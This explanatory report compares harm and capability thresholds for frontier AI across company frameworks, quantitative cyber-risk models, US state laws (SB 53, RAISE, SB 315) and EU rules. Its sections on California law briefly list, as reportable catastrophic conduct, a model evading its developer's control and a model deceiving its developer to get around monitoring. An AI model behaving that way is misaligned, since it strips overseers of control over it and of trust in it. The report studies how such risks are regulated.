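For example, the bank from the first section expected a $40 million outage once in twenty years, which is a 5 per cent chance each year. Suppose the agent raises that chance to 7 per cent. If the bank sets X at $40 million and Y at one percentage point, the agent fails because it adds two points, or $800,000 a year in expected losses. The rule doesn't mention any capability, so even an agent with no hacking skill can fail it. However, applying the rule still requires someone to estimate the 7 per cent.

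Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, mainly because risk thresholds apply directly to what society cares about. A capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers, so that a company accepts no more risk from biology than from cyberattacks. Capability thresholds set separately for the two areas could permit very different amounts of risk without anyone intending it.

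Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to deceive itself. A company that has built an expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that its estimated risk is acceptable, whatever the estimate is. Finally, a limit on risk does not prescribe particular safeguards, so regulators need not rewrite it when better ones appear.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Few incidents have occurred, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which know more about likely attackers. A company that can't dispute the limit can still be tempted to produce a low risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the calculation would make that estimate look more plausible.

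It is also not obvious where to set Y. A survey they cite found that the yearly likelihood different industries and countries accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that divided cyberattacks into nine types and gave each the full allowance would permit roughly nine times the intended risk.

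For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. As risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could inform release decisions more directly. Their scheme therefore uses harm, at least in principle, to determine the capability thresholds, and capability tests to check whether a model has reached them.

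### Estimating one kind of attack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to produce the missing estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method and argues for using numbers. A forecast that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion is much easier to refute than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly", and a regulator can compare the dollar figure with a limit.

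In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They chose the scenarios, broke each into parts and estimated the yearly damage without AI. They used test scores to indicate how much an AI model could help attackers, and asked experts how each input to that estimate would change if attackers had a model with a given score. They combined the answers by drawing many random samples from the experts' ranges.

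One scenario is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals steal a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Without AI, the estimated damage is roughly $102 million a year (10 criminal groups × 200 attacks per group × a 6.4 per cent chance of success × about $0.8 million per success). The chance of success is low because an attack must get through every step in a series, so the probabilities multiply. Even with a 90 per cent chance at each of nine steps, only 39 per cent of attacks would succeed. The damage per success consists of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing.

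To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench has tasks based on 40 real software flaws. The experts estimated each input assuming that a model could solve a particular task. For example, they might be told that a model can exploit a certain flaw, and then estimate how many groups would attempt this kind of attack. The ranges below are for the best models of late 2025.

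| Input | Without AI | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 0.44% to 15.1% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $279,000 to $1.84 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. The chance of success has the widest range of the inputs, a factor of 34, although across all nine scenarios no single input explained most of the uncertainty. The estimate of total damage without AI, $102 million, is a product of best estimates, while the most likely total with AI, $103 million, is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is well above it. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

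With a range this wide, the wording of a risk threshold can determine whether it is met. The estimate would meet a rule that the most likely annual damage must stay below $1 billion, since the most likely figure is just over a tenth of that limit. It would not meet a rule allowing at most a 5 per cent chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion, because the 95th percentile is $1.75 billion.

The figures in the right-hand column also came from an AI model. Nine human experts worked on the ransomware scenario, but the method needed thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary specialists. The model's probability estimates were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates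 as with the model's. In two of the nine scenarios, the model's estimates implied that AI would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated specialists' view that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their estimates having narrower ranges than the baseline.

Some links between test and harm are weak. Murray and colleagues tied the size of ransoms to Cybench, but concede that the two are probably not closely related. They also assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the model, and left out any new defences. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now and see more value in comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps most. Publishing the inputs also lets a critic who rejects the total identify the number to dispute, which isn't possible with Meta's phrase "substantially contribute".

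### From a test result to an annual loss

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, built a broader and rougher model, covering ten types of cyberattack that together cause an estimated $500 billion of damage a year without AI. Their evidence of AI capability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no model completed before 2026. Of two models released that April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one, and they use the later figure.

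The following calculation is illustrative. It uses their inputs for ransomware attacks on large companies, most of which are their own assumptions and not measurements. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year. A publicly available model with the abilities of Mythos Preview adds 10 per cent, or 5,000 attempts. The test result of 6 in 10 becomes a 60 per cent chance of success, and each success costs $4 million:

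5,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Input changed | Values compared | Annual loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 2 in 10, or 6 in 10 | $4 billion to $12 billion | 3 |
| Source of the chance of success | Step-by-step estimate (8.4%), or test result (60%) | $1.7 billion to $12 billion | 7 |
| Global cybercrime damage without AI | $100 billion, or $1 trillion | $2.4 billion to $24 billion | 10 |
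| Who can use the model | Vetted customers only, or anyone who downloads it | $0.11 billion to $24 billion | 222 |

Access to the model has the largest effect on the loss. Moving from vetted customers to open weights changes the loss far more than tripling the test score does, although the model's abilities stay the same. Access is also one of the inputs with the least evidence behind it. Anterola and colleagues assumed that restricting a model to vetted customers would cut the harm from this class of attacker to 0.9 per cent of what public access would cause, and they describe such figures as targets for an audit to check, not as measured effects.

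The 60 per cent figure is doubtful for a different reason. The test starts from a fixed point of entry, and success in a simulation is not the same as success against a real company. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, using values from SaferAI's work on small firms, gives 8.4 per cent for what is meant to be the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

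The test result matters even less when they add up all ten types of attack. A publicly available model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of damage a year, and one that completed it 6 times in 10 would add $67.9 billion. About three quarters of the larger figure comes from phishing, common malware and other simple attacks, which they assume AI would assist whatever the test showed. They also assume that AI would not help defenders. If defenders' use of AI prevented 75 per cent of the added harm from the simple attacks, the $67.9 billion would fall to $30.7 billion.

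These annual totals are not comparable with a harm threshold of $1 billion for a single incident. The $12 billion in the example comes from 3,000 successful attacks at $4 million each, all far below that threshold. The damage would rank far above most disasters on a scale that counted yearly totals, but a scale that counted only the worst single event would miss all of it.

Anterola and colleagues still base their proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks on capability. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at a rate clearly above zero within a fixed computing budget. They add that the case for this threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. For biological weapons, they chose casualties as the unit of harm but found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

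## Casualty and damage thresholds in American state law

Unlike Google and Meta, three American states have set numerical thresholds for harm. California, New York and Illinois all regulate *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train, and all use the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI adopted these figures for its newer framework. The state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, and the threshold helps determine which dangers the plans must address and which incidents developers must report. None of the three laws bans a model for crossing the threshold.

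### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
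- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The unit of harm is technology-neutral. A coroner can count the dead, and a loss adjuster can value a ruined factory, without knowing whether AI played any part. But the unit is vague in places. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law counts intangible property but not a fall in the value of shares. It is unclear whether costs such as the bank's penalties and lost business are "damage to, or loss of, property".

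The cause condition is much less neutral. Suppose a release of toxic gas kills 60 people:

| How the release happens | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| A worker at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve | No, because no frontier model took part |
| A frontier model running the plant opens the wrong valve by mistake | No, because an honest mistake is not on the list |
| A frontier model gives an attacker expert-level help to make and release the gas | Yes |
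| A frontier model tells the attacker only what a public textbook explains | No, because SB 53 excludes information available elsewhere in similar form |

The exclusion for public information works like the uplift baselines in company frameworks. The information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's would have given the same answer.

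Strictly speaking, the list describes a model's behaviour in an incident rather than its abilities. After a disaster, investigators could apply most of it using records of that behaviour, without testing what the model can do. But "expert-level" describes a degree of ability, and the list has its origins in capabilities. An earlier draft required the incident to involve a "dangerous capability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes how amendments in September 2025 merged the definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk.

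California's SB 53 relies explicitly on capabilities to classify risk before a disaster. The law requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Developers choose these thresholds themselves, so advance classification depends on company frameworks like those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Which incidents need actual harm

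SB 53 also defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Incident | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, on the natural reading above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold |
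| The developer loses control of a model | A death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

The law therefore uses several levels of severity. A loss of control that breaks one person's arm must be reported, but thieves could use stolen model weights to destroy $900 million of property without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. By contrast, the act's whistleblower chapter includes property damage in its version of the weight-theft category.

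Waiting for an injury is especially awkward when weights are stolen. The developer may discover the theft at once, but any injury would probably happen months later, far from its systems and without its knowledge. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but a theft does not count as an incident until it has hurt someone.

California had considered a broader rule. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made near misses reportable if they "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists the theft or escape of weights and the critical failure of safety controls among such incidents. SB 53 keeps this risk-based test only for deception.

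### From SB 1047 to a shared template

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses an early draft of the bill, from March 2024, which defined a "hazardous capability" by the harms it could enable, such as $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Developers would have had to rule out such a capability or add safeguards before training.

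The vetoed version defined "critical harm" instead. It referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and set the money threshold at $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for certain autonomous conduct. It covered a model that gave precise instructions for such a cyberattack, even if people carried it out. Under SB 53, by contrast, an AI-assisted attack could fall outside the definition if a criminal gang supervised every step, because the model would have had meaningful human oversight.

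SB 1047 also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. That clause came closer than anything in the later laws to defining AI catastrophe by its outcome alone. The 60 deaths from the mistaken valve could plausibly have counted, since they are arguably mass casualties regardless of what the model was doing. But a developer would have had to guess which harms a court would consider comparable.

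New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in the New York State Legislature, set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 kept those figures and barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The resulting amendment, the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the text with California's definitions and dropped the deployment ban. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027.

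Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It repeats the same threshold, list of conduct and four kinds of incident, and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one core template. Their remaining differences include the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

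### Coverage by compute and revenue

The same harm can fall inside or outside these laws depending on who made the model. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The act requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework. Its civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a company with revenue of $400 million that concealed 60 deaths would break the reporting rule without facing a civil penalty under the act.

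Neither test measures abilities or harm. Training compute is a rough proxy for ability, but a developer can calculate it before training begins. California's Department of Technology must review the coverage definitions every year from 2027. The act directs it towards simple tests that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply early, which they can't do with a test of a finished model's abilities.

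Earlier drafts tied coverage more closely to a model's abilities. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 included models that developers could expect to match a covered model on common benchmarks. New York's original bill included models made by *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one and may gain similar abilities with much less compute. The current laws have no such clauses.

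According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), three business groups objected to the revenue test. They argued that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of an influential model. The objection is sound if the aim is to cover every dangerous model. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need more legislation.

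### Reasons for a high, simple threshold

According to SB 53's findings, lawmakers wanted to regulate the most advanced systems without burdening companies behind the frontier. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, had defended SB 1047 in similar terms, calling it "reasonable" and "light-touch" in Fortune (2024). After the veto of SB 1047, legislators made SB 53 much narrower. The September amendments, which the Assembly committee attributes to "opposition concerns", raised the revenue threshold above $100 million, removed an audit requirement, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

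A high threshold also suits laws about catastrophe. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, told the Illinois Senate Democrats that its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Numbers are also easier to apply than adjectives. The business groups complained that "specific and substantial danger", a phrase in SB 53's whistleblower rules, was too subjective and asked for a bright line, which a count of 51 deaths provides.

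These reasons support some high number, but not 50 in particular. SB 53's findings don't explain the choice, and its earlier draft used 100. The Assembly committee's analysis shortens the threshold to "50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", omitting serious injuries, which greatly affect what the threshold means.

### The price of a life in an "or"

Dividing the money threshold by the number of people gives the rate that each pairing suggests.

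| Law or bill | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | None, since there is no number |
| RAISE as introduced, and SB 53's earlier draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, SB 315 and RAISE as amended | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |

The US transport department's figure of $14.2 million lies between the two rates. But the laws count a serious injury the same as a death. On the road-injury scale, a level 3 or "serious" injury equals 0.105 of a death, so an incident with 50 such injuries and no deaths would equal 5.25 deaths and imply a rate of about $190 million per death.

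The casualty and damage figures are separate triggers joined by "or", so legislators who halved the number of people did not necessarily double the value they placed on a life. An airline may charge extra for a bag that weighs more than 23 kilograms or measures more than 158 centimetres without believing that a kilogram is worth about seven centimetres. A legislature can likewise think 51 deaths far worse than a $1 billion loss and still want developers to plan for both.

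The laws also don't add casualties and property damage together, as they would if they set an exchange rate between the two. Suppose an attack kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property. At $20 million per person, the total harm would be $1.7 billion, well over the damage threshold, but the attack meets neither trigger under any of the three laws. The $20 million rate follows only from reading the threshold as one level of a severity scale.

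### Fixed dollars

A fixed dollar threshold loses real value with inflation, unlike a death count. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold every year for inflation in California, but none of the three laws that use the shared template adjusts its $1 billion threshold.

If inflation is 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys today. An attack that destroys $750 million of property now falls short of the $1 billion threshold, but the same destruction in ten years would cost about $1.01 billion and would meet it. Inflation therefore gradually lowers the real threshold for property damage but does not affect the threshold for deaths.

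The transport department's value of a statistical life grew by about 3.5 per cent a year between 2012 and 2025. If that growth continues, the value will reach $20 million in about 2035, and $1 billion will equal 50 statistical lives. After that, if the damage threshold is still $1 billion, it will be lower than the casualty threshold by the department's valuation.

Legislators can correct the harm threshold, but California's yearly review covers only the definitions of models and developers. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend any update to the law, starting in 2028 and 2029.

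### One incident or twenty-six

"Single incident" is harder to apply to AI than to a factory explosion. The identical mistakes at 26 banks would not count in any case, because a mistaken setting is not on the list of conduct. Suppose instead that each agent, unsupervised, took $40 million of customers' money in a way that would be theft if a human did it. The total loss exceeds the threshold if the thefts are one incident, but if they are 26 incidents, each loss is only 4 per cent of the threshold.

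None of the three laws defines "incident". The thefts can reasonably be counted together because copies of a model share the same weights, so one flaw can make all of them fail in the same way. Twenty-six dishonest clerks would be unlikely to steal on the same morning unless they had conspired. But a shared model can't be enough by itself, or every theft by any copy over several years would count as a single incident.

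An earlier draft of SB 53 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to combine the thefts, and SB 1047 referred to a "series of cyberattacks". A court might infer from SB 53's shorter final wording that legislators wanted a narrower rule. Or it might decide that one coordinated operation is a single incident in the ordinary sense.

A rule for combining events would settle many such cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that SB 53 has no such rule, whereas European rules for financial firms combine technology incidents that share a root cause. Under the European approach, the 26 thefts would count as one event if investigators traced them to the same flaw. The 3,000 successful ransomware attacks in Anterola and colleagues' estimate would probably still count separately if different gangs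 chose the targets, even if every gang used the same model.

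## Risk tiers and serious incidents in European Union law

A single death can be a "serious incident" under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), whereas the American state laws start at more than 50 casualties. The Act also covers many more kinds of AI. It classifies systems by their purpose, general-purpose models by their capability, and events by the harm they have caused. Only the last is a harm threshold, and the other two determine who has to report the harm.

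### Classification by use

The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, in which people are treated badly without justification in one setting because of how they behaved in another. It classes other uses as *high-risk* and sets requirements for them in areas such as data quality, documentation and risk management. Uses in a lighter class, usually called *limited risk*, must meet disclosure requirements, such as marking AI-generated images.

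A system can be high-risk because of the area in which people use it. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists eight such areas, including employment, education, policing, the courts, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

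Neither route involves testing a system's abilities. A model that an employer uses to rank job applicants is high-risk whether it is small or the most capable in the world. A developer can therefore classify a system by its purpose before it has hurt anyone, without forecasting losses.

A list of uses can miss hazards that arise outside those uses. At the bank from the first section, a tool that scores loan applicants would be high-risk. The agent that can halt every payment probably wouldn't be, because maintaining payment software is not a listed use and a payment failure doesn't normally endanger anyone's safety. Giving the agent its login wouldn't change its class if its purpose stayed the same.

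The definition of a safety component comes closer to measuring the hazard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept two tests. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. An engineer can apply the second test to a component, such as a car's brakes, by asking what happens when it fails, regardless of its capabilities. The amendment excludes systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

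The Omnibus also added two bans that do refer to capabilities, one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans cover any system built for either purpose. They also cover a system without adequate safeguards if its design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result. An ordinary photo editor could therefore become illegal to sell after an update, even if its advertised use stayed the same. The bans still allow a developer with adequate safeguards to keep the underlying ability.

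### Classification by compute and capability

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act classifies it differently. A model has *systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such capabilities. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Hoffmann and Frase's framework, places GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class.

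The capability definition is relative, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears, and an older model could fall below it without becoming any less dangerous. But the compute threshold is fixed, so more models exceed it as training runs grow. The experts who drafted a code of practice for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the threshold suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed but might soon be unsuitable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold, but the Omnibus did not.

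Further training adds to a model's training compute, but new tools such as a web browser or a bank login don't, so a model below the threshold stays below it when someone gives it those tools.

The definition of systemic risk also limits which harms count. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. If identical agents made the same mistaken change at 26 banks and caused a $1.04 billion loss, the harm would be large and widespread. But a much weaker model could make the same mistake, so the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities, however large the loss.

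### Tiers in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties for systemic-risk models. For each systemic risk, a signatory normally sets tiers and describes in advance the safeguards each tier would require. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached.

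Developers may add other elements to a tier, including risk estimates and the model's *propensities* (tendencies such as deceiving its users). For example, a tier could begin when a model can complete the 32-step simulated attack in Anterola and colleagues' study and is expected to add more than €1 billion in damage a year. Without the first condition, the tier would break the Code's rule, however good the damage estimate was.

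Under the Code, a developer may use criteria other than tiers for a risk that tiers don't suit, except for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote the three cyber tiers in its newer framework to meet these rules, which partly explains why those tiers describe capabilities.

Signatories must still estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can combine a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or it can be a single word such as "moderate", so two companies could both comply with estimates that nobody could compare. The estimates help signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they need not determine a tier.

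Tools matter more under the Code than under the compute presumption. The Code's list of sources of systemic risk includes access to tools, access to critical infrastructure, the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the surroundings. If extra tools materially change a model's capabilities or affordances, its developer must normally update the risk report, and must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The model remains in the systemic-risk class but could move to a higher tier.

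### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

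The definition doesn't mention any capability. If a frontier model opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant and 60 people die, the event meets the definition, although it would not fall under California's list of conduct. Because the classification depends on the result, the model's tools don't affect it, but an agent with more permissions can cause more such events.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses much the same cause condition as Hoffmann and Frase, although a probable causal link is enough. A system can also cause harm indirectly through a person's actions, as when it misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The Commission would exclude harm that results from users' own unexpected errors.

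The bank's outage would probably not qualify as a serious incident, for reasons unrelated to AI. Payments resumed after six hours, so the disruption was reversible, and compensation and lost business are not obviously harm to property. Under the draft guidance, the disruption could have counted as irreversible if the agent had destroyed transaction records that nobody could reconstruct.

For infrastructure, the Commission borrows a measure of severity from NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. The Commission would treat a disruption as serious under the AI Act if a company has reported it as a severe operational disruption under NIS2, it is irreversible, and AI caused it. The severity test would be largely technology-neutral, and the AI Act would add the requirement that AI be the cause.

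The duty to report is narrower than the definition of a serious incident, because the Act requires reports only about high-risk systems and systemic-risk models. A death caused by a system in neither class would fit the definition, but the Act would not require anyone to report it.

### Deadlines as a severity ranking

The deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. It is counted from the day the developer learns of the incident or, under the Code, learns that its model was involved.

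| Type of incident | High-risk systems, under the Act | Systemic-risk models, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
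| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

If the reporting deadlines were used as a severity scale, they would rank a destroyed power substation above a death, and the Code's deadlines would also rank stolen model weights above a death. They would rank types of harm regardless of amount, since a developer has ten days to report an incident, whether it killed one person or 500.

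The order makes more sense as a ranking of urgency, because authorities may still be able to contain a failing power grid or an intruder in a network, but they cannot reverse a death. *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents* does require the general 15-day period to take account of the incident's severity, and signatories of the Code commit to matching the detail of their reports to the severity of the incident. Neither document grades severity any further.

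The Code's five-day deadline for stolen weights applies even if nobody has been hurt, unlike California's reporting rule.

### Open wording and DORA's numbers

Several of these categories depend on the word "serious". In its draft guidance, the European Commission gives examples of serious harm to health, including life-threatening illness, a condition requiring a hospital stay, and temporary impairment of a body function. Read literally, the last example would cover a wrist in plaster for six weeks. The Act doesn't use the word "serious" for breaches of fundamental rights, but the Commission would require reports only of those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, for example when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity.

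The Commission offers one numerical test of severity, which is that damage to property should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, although it gives more weight to whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose. A percentage is an odd unit for a severity scale, because €150 of damage to a €2,000 laptop would meet the threshold while €40 million of damage to a €1 billion factory would not.

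The EU has set numerical thresholds elsewhere, in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures at banks and other financial firms. Gomez and colleagues list these thresholds, which appear below beside the nearest wording for AI.

| Measure | DORA | AI Act and draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 10 per cent of users, or 100,000 clients | "Large scale", for breaches of rights |
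| Duration | More than 24 hours | "Irreversible", for infrastructure |
| Countries | Two or more member states | Several member states, for widespread infringements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 | "Serious" harm to property, above 5 per cent of its price |

None of DORA's four measures mentions AI, so the bank outage would score the same whether the agent or the clerk caused it. Its $40 million cost is several hundred times DORA's threshold, but it probably isn't a serious incident under the AI Act.

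The Commission's case for open wording is mostly implicit. It describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and a high numerical threshold would hide small incidents that form a pattern. The Commission also treats the focus on serious incidents as a way to spare authorities reports that need no action. The Code contains a more direct argument. Its signatories agree to interpret their commitments by their purpose because AI develops so quickly, to keep the Code "future-proof".

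Critics object that developers can't test against such wording. Gomez and colleagues argue that "serious harm to a person's health" depends on a measurable level of seriousness, which developers don't have. They also criticise the Act's other triggers in their stress test of reporting rules. For fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its own data. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition for similar reasons.

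The objection is fair, but numerical thresholds alone would not resolve it. A bank can apply DORA's thresholds because it knows how many clients it has, how long its systems were down and what the failure cost. An AI developer often can't see whether a user ended up in hospital, so a threshold of ten hospital stays would be no easier to apply. A developer also can't test a new model directly for future hospital stays, but it can test the model's abilities before release, which is presumably one reason the Code bases its measurable tiers on them.

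### Duties in force in December 2026

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law left the definition of a serious incident and the reporting deadlines unchanged, but postponed the high-risk requirements. These requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, instead of in August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a year later than planned.

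The Omnibus did not postpone the article on incident reports. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two later dates for reporting. It also still lists the Commission's incident guidance as a draft. Once the duty to report starts, a company that built both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it will often report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority.

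Other parts of the Act already apply. The original bans took effect in February 2025 and the two new ones on 2 December 2026. The transparency duties began in August 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* sets out, but developers of existing systems had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content.

Duties for systemic-risk models began in August 2025 and include reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting form based on the Code's list of required information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). For now, the deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days therefore apply only to companies that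 have signed the voluntary Code, and only for models that the Act selects by capability.

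## Severity scales used in AI incident databases

People who record AI incidents start from harm that has already happened, so they have less need to sort models by capability. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection of such cases, takes submissions from the public and from experts, mostly news reports. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then rates the severity of each incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the project covers 1,600 incidents.

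The tracker's scale comes close to measuring AI harm without reference to capabilities. The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention capabilities either, but it is a single threshold, whereas the tracker has five levels for each type of harm.

### Thirteen categories, five levels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, and an incident gets a separate level in each, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten categories come from the harm taxonomy that CSET built on Hoffmann and Frase's framework: deaths and injuries, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, discrimination, privacy breaches, rights violations, and harm to democratic norms. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

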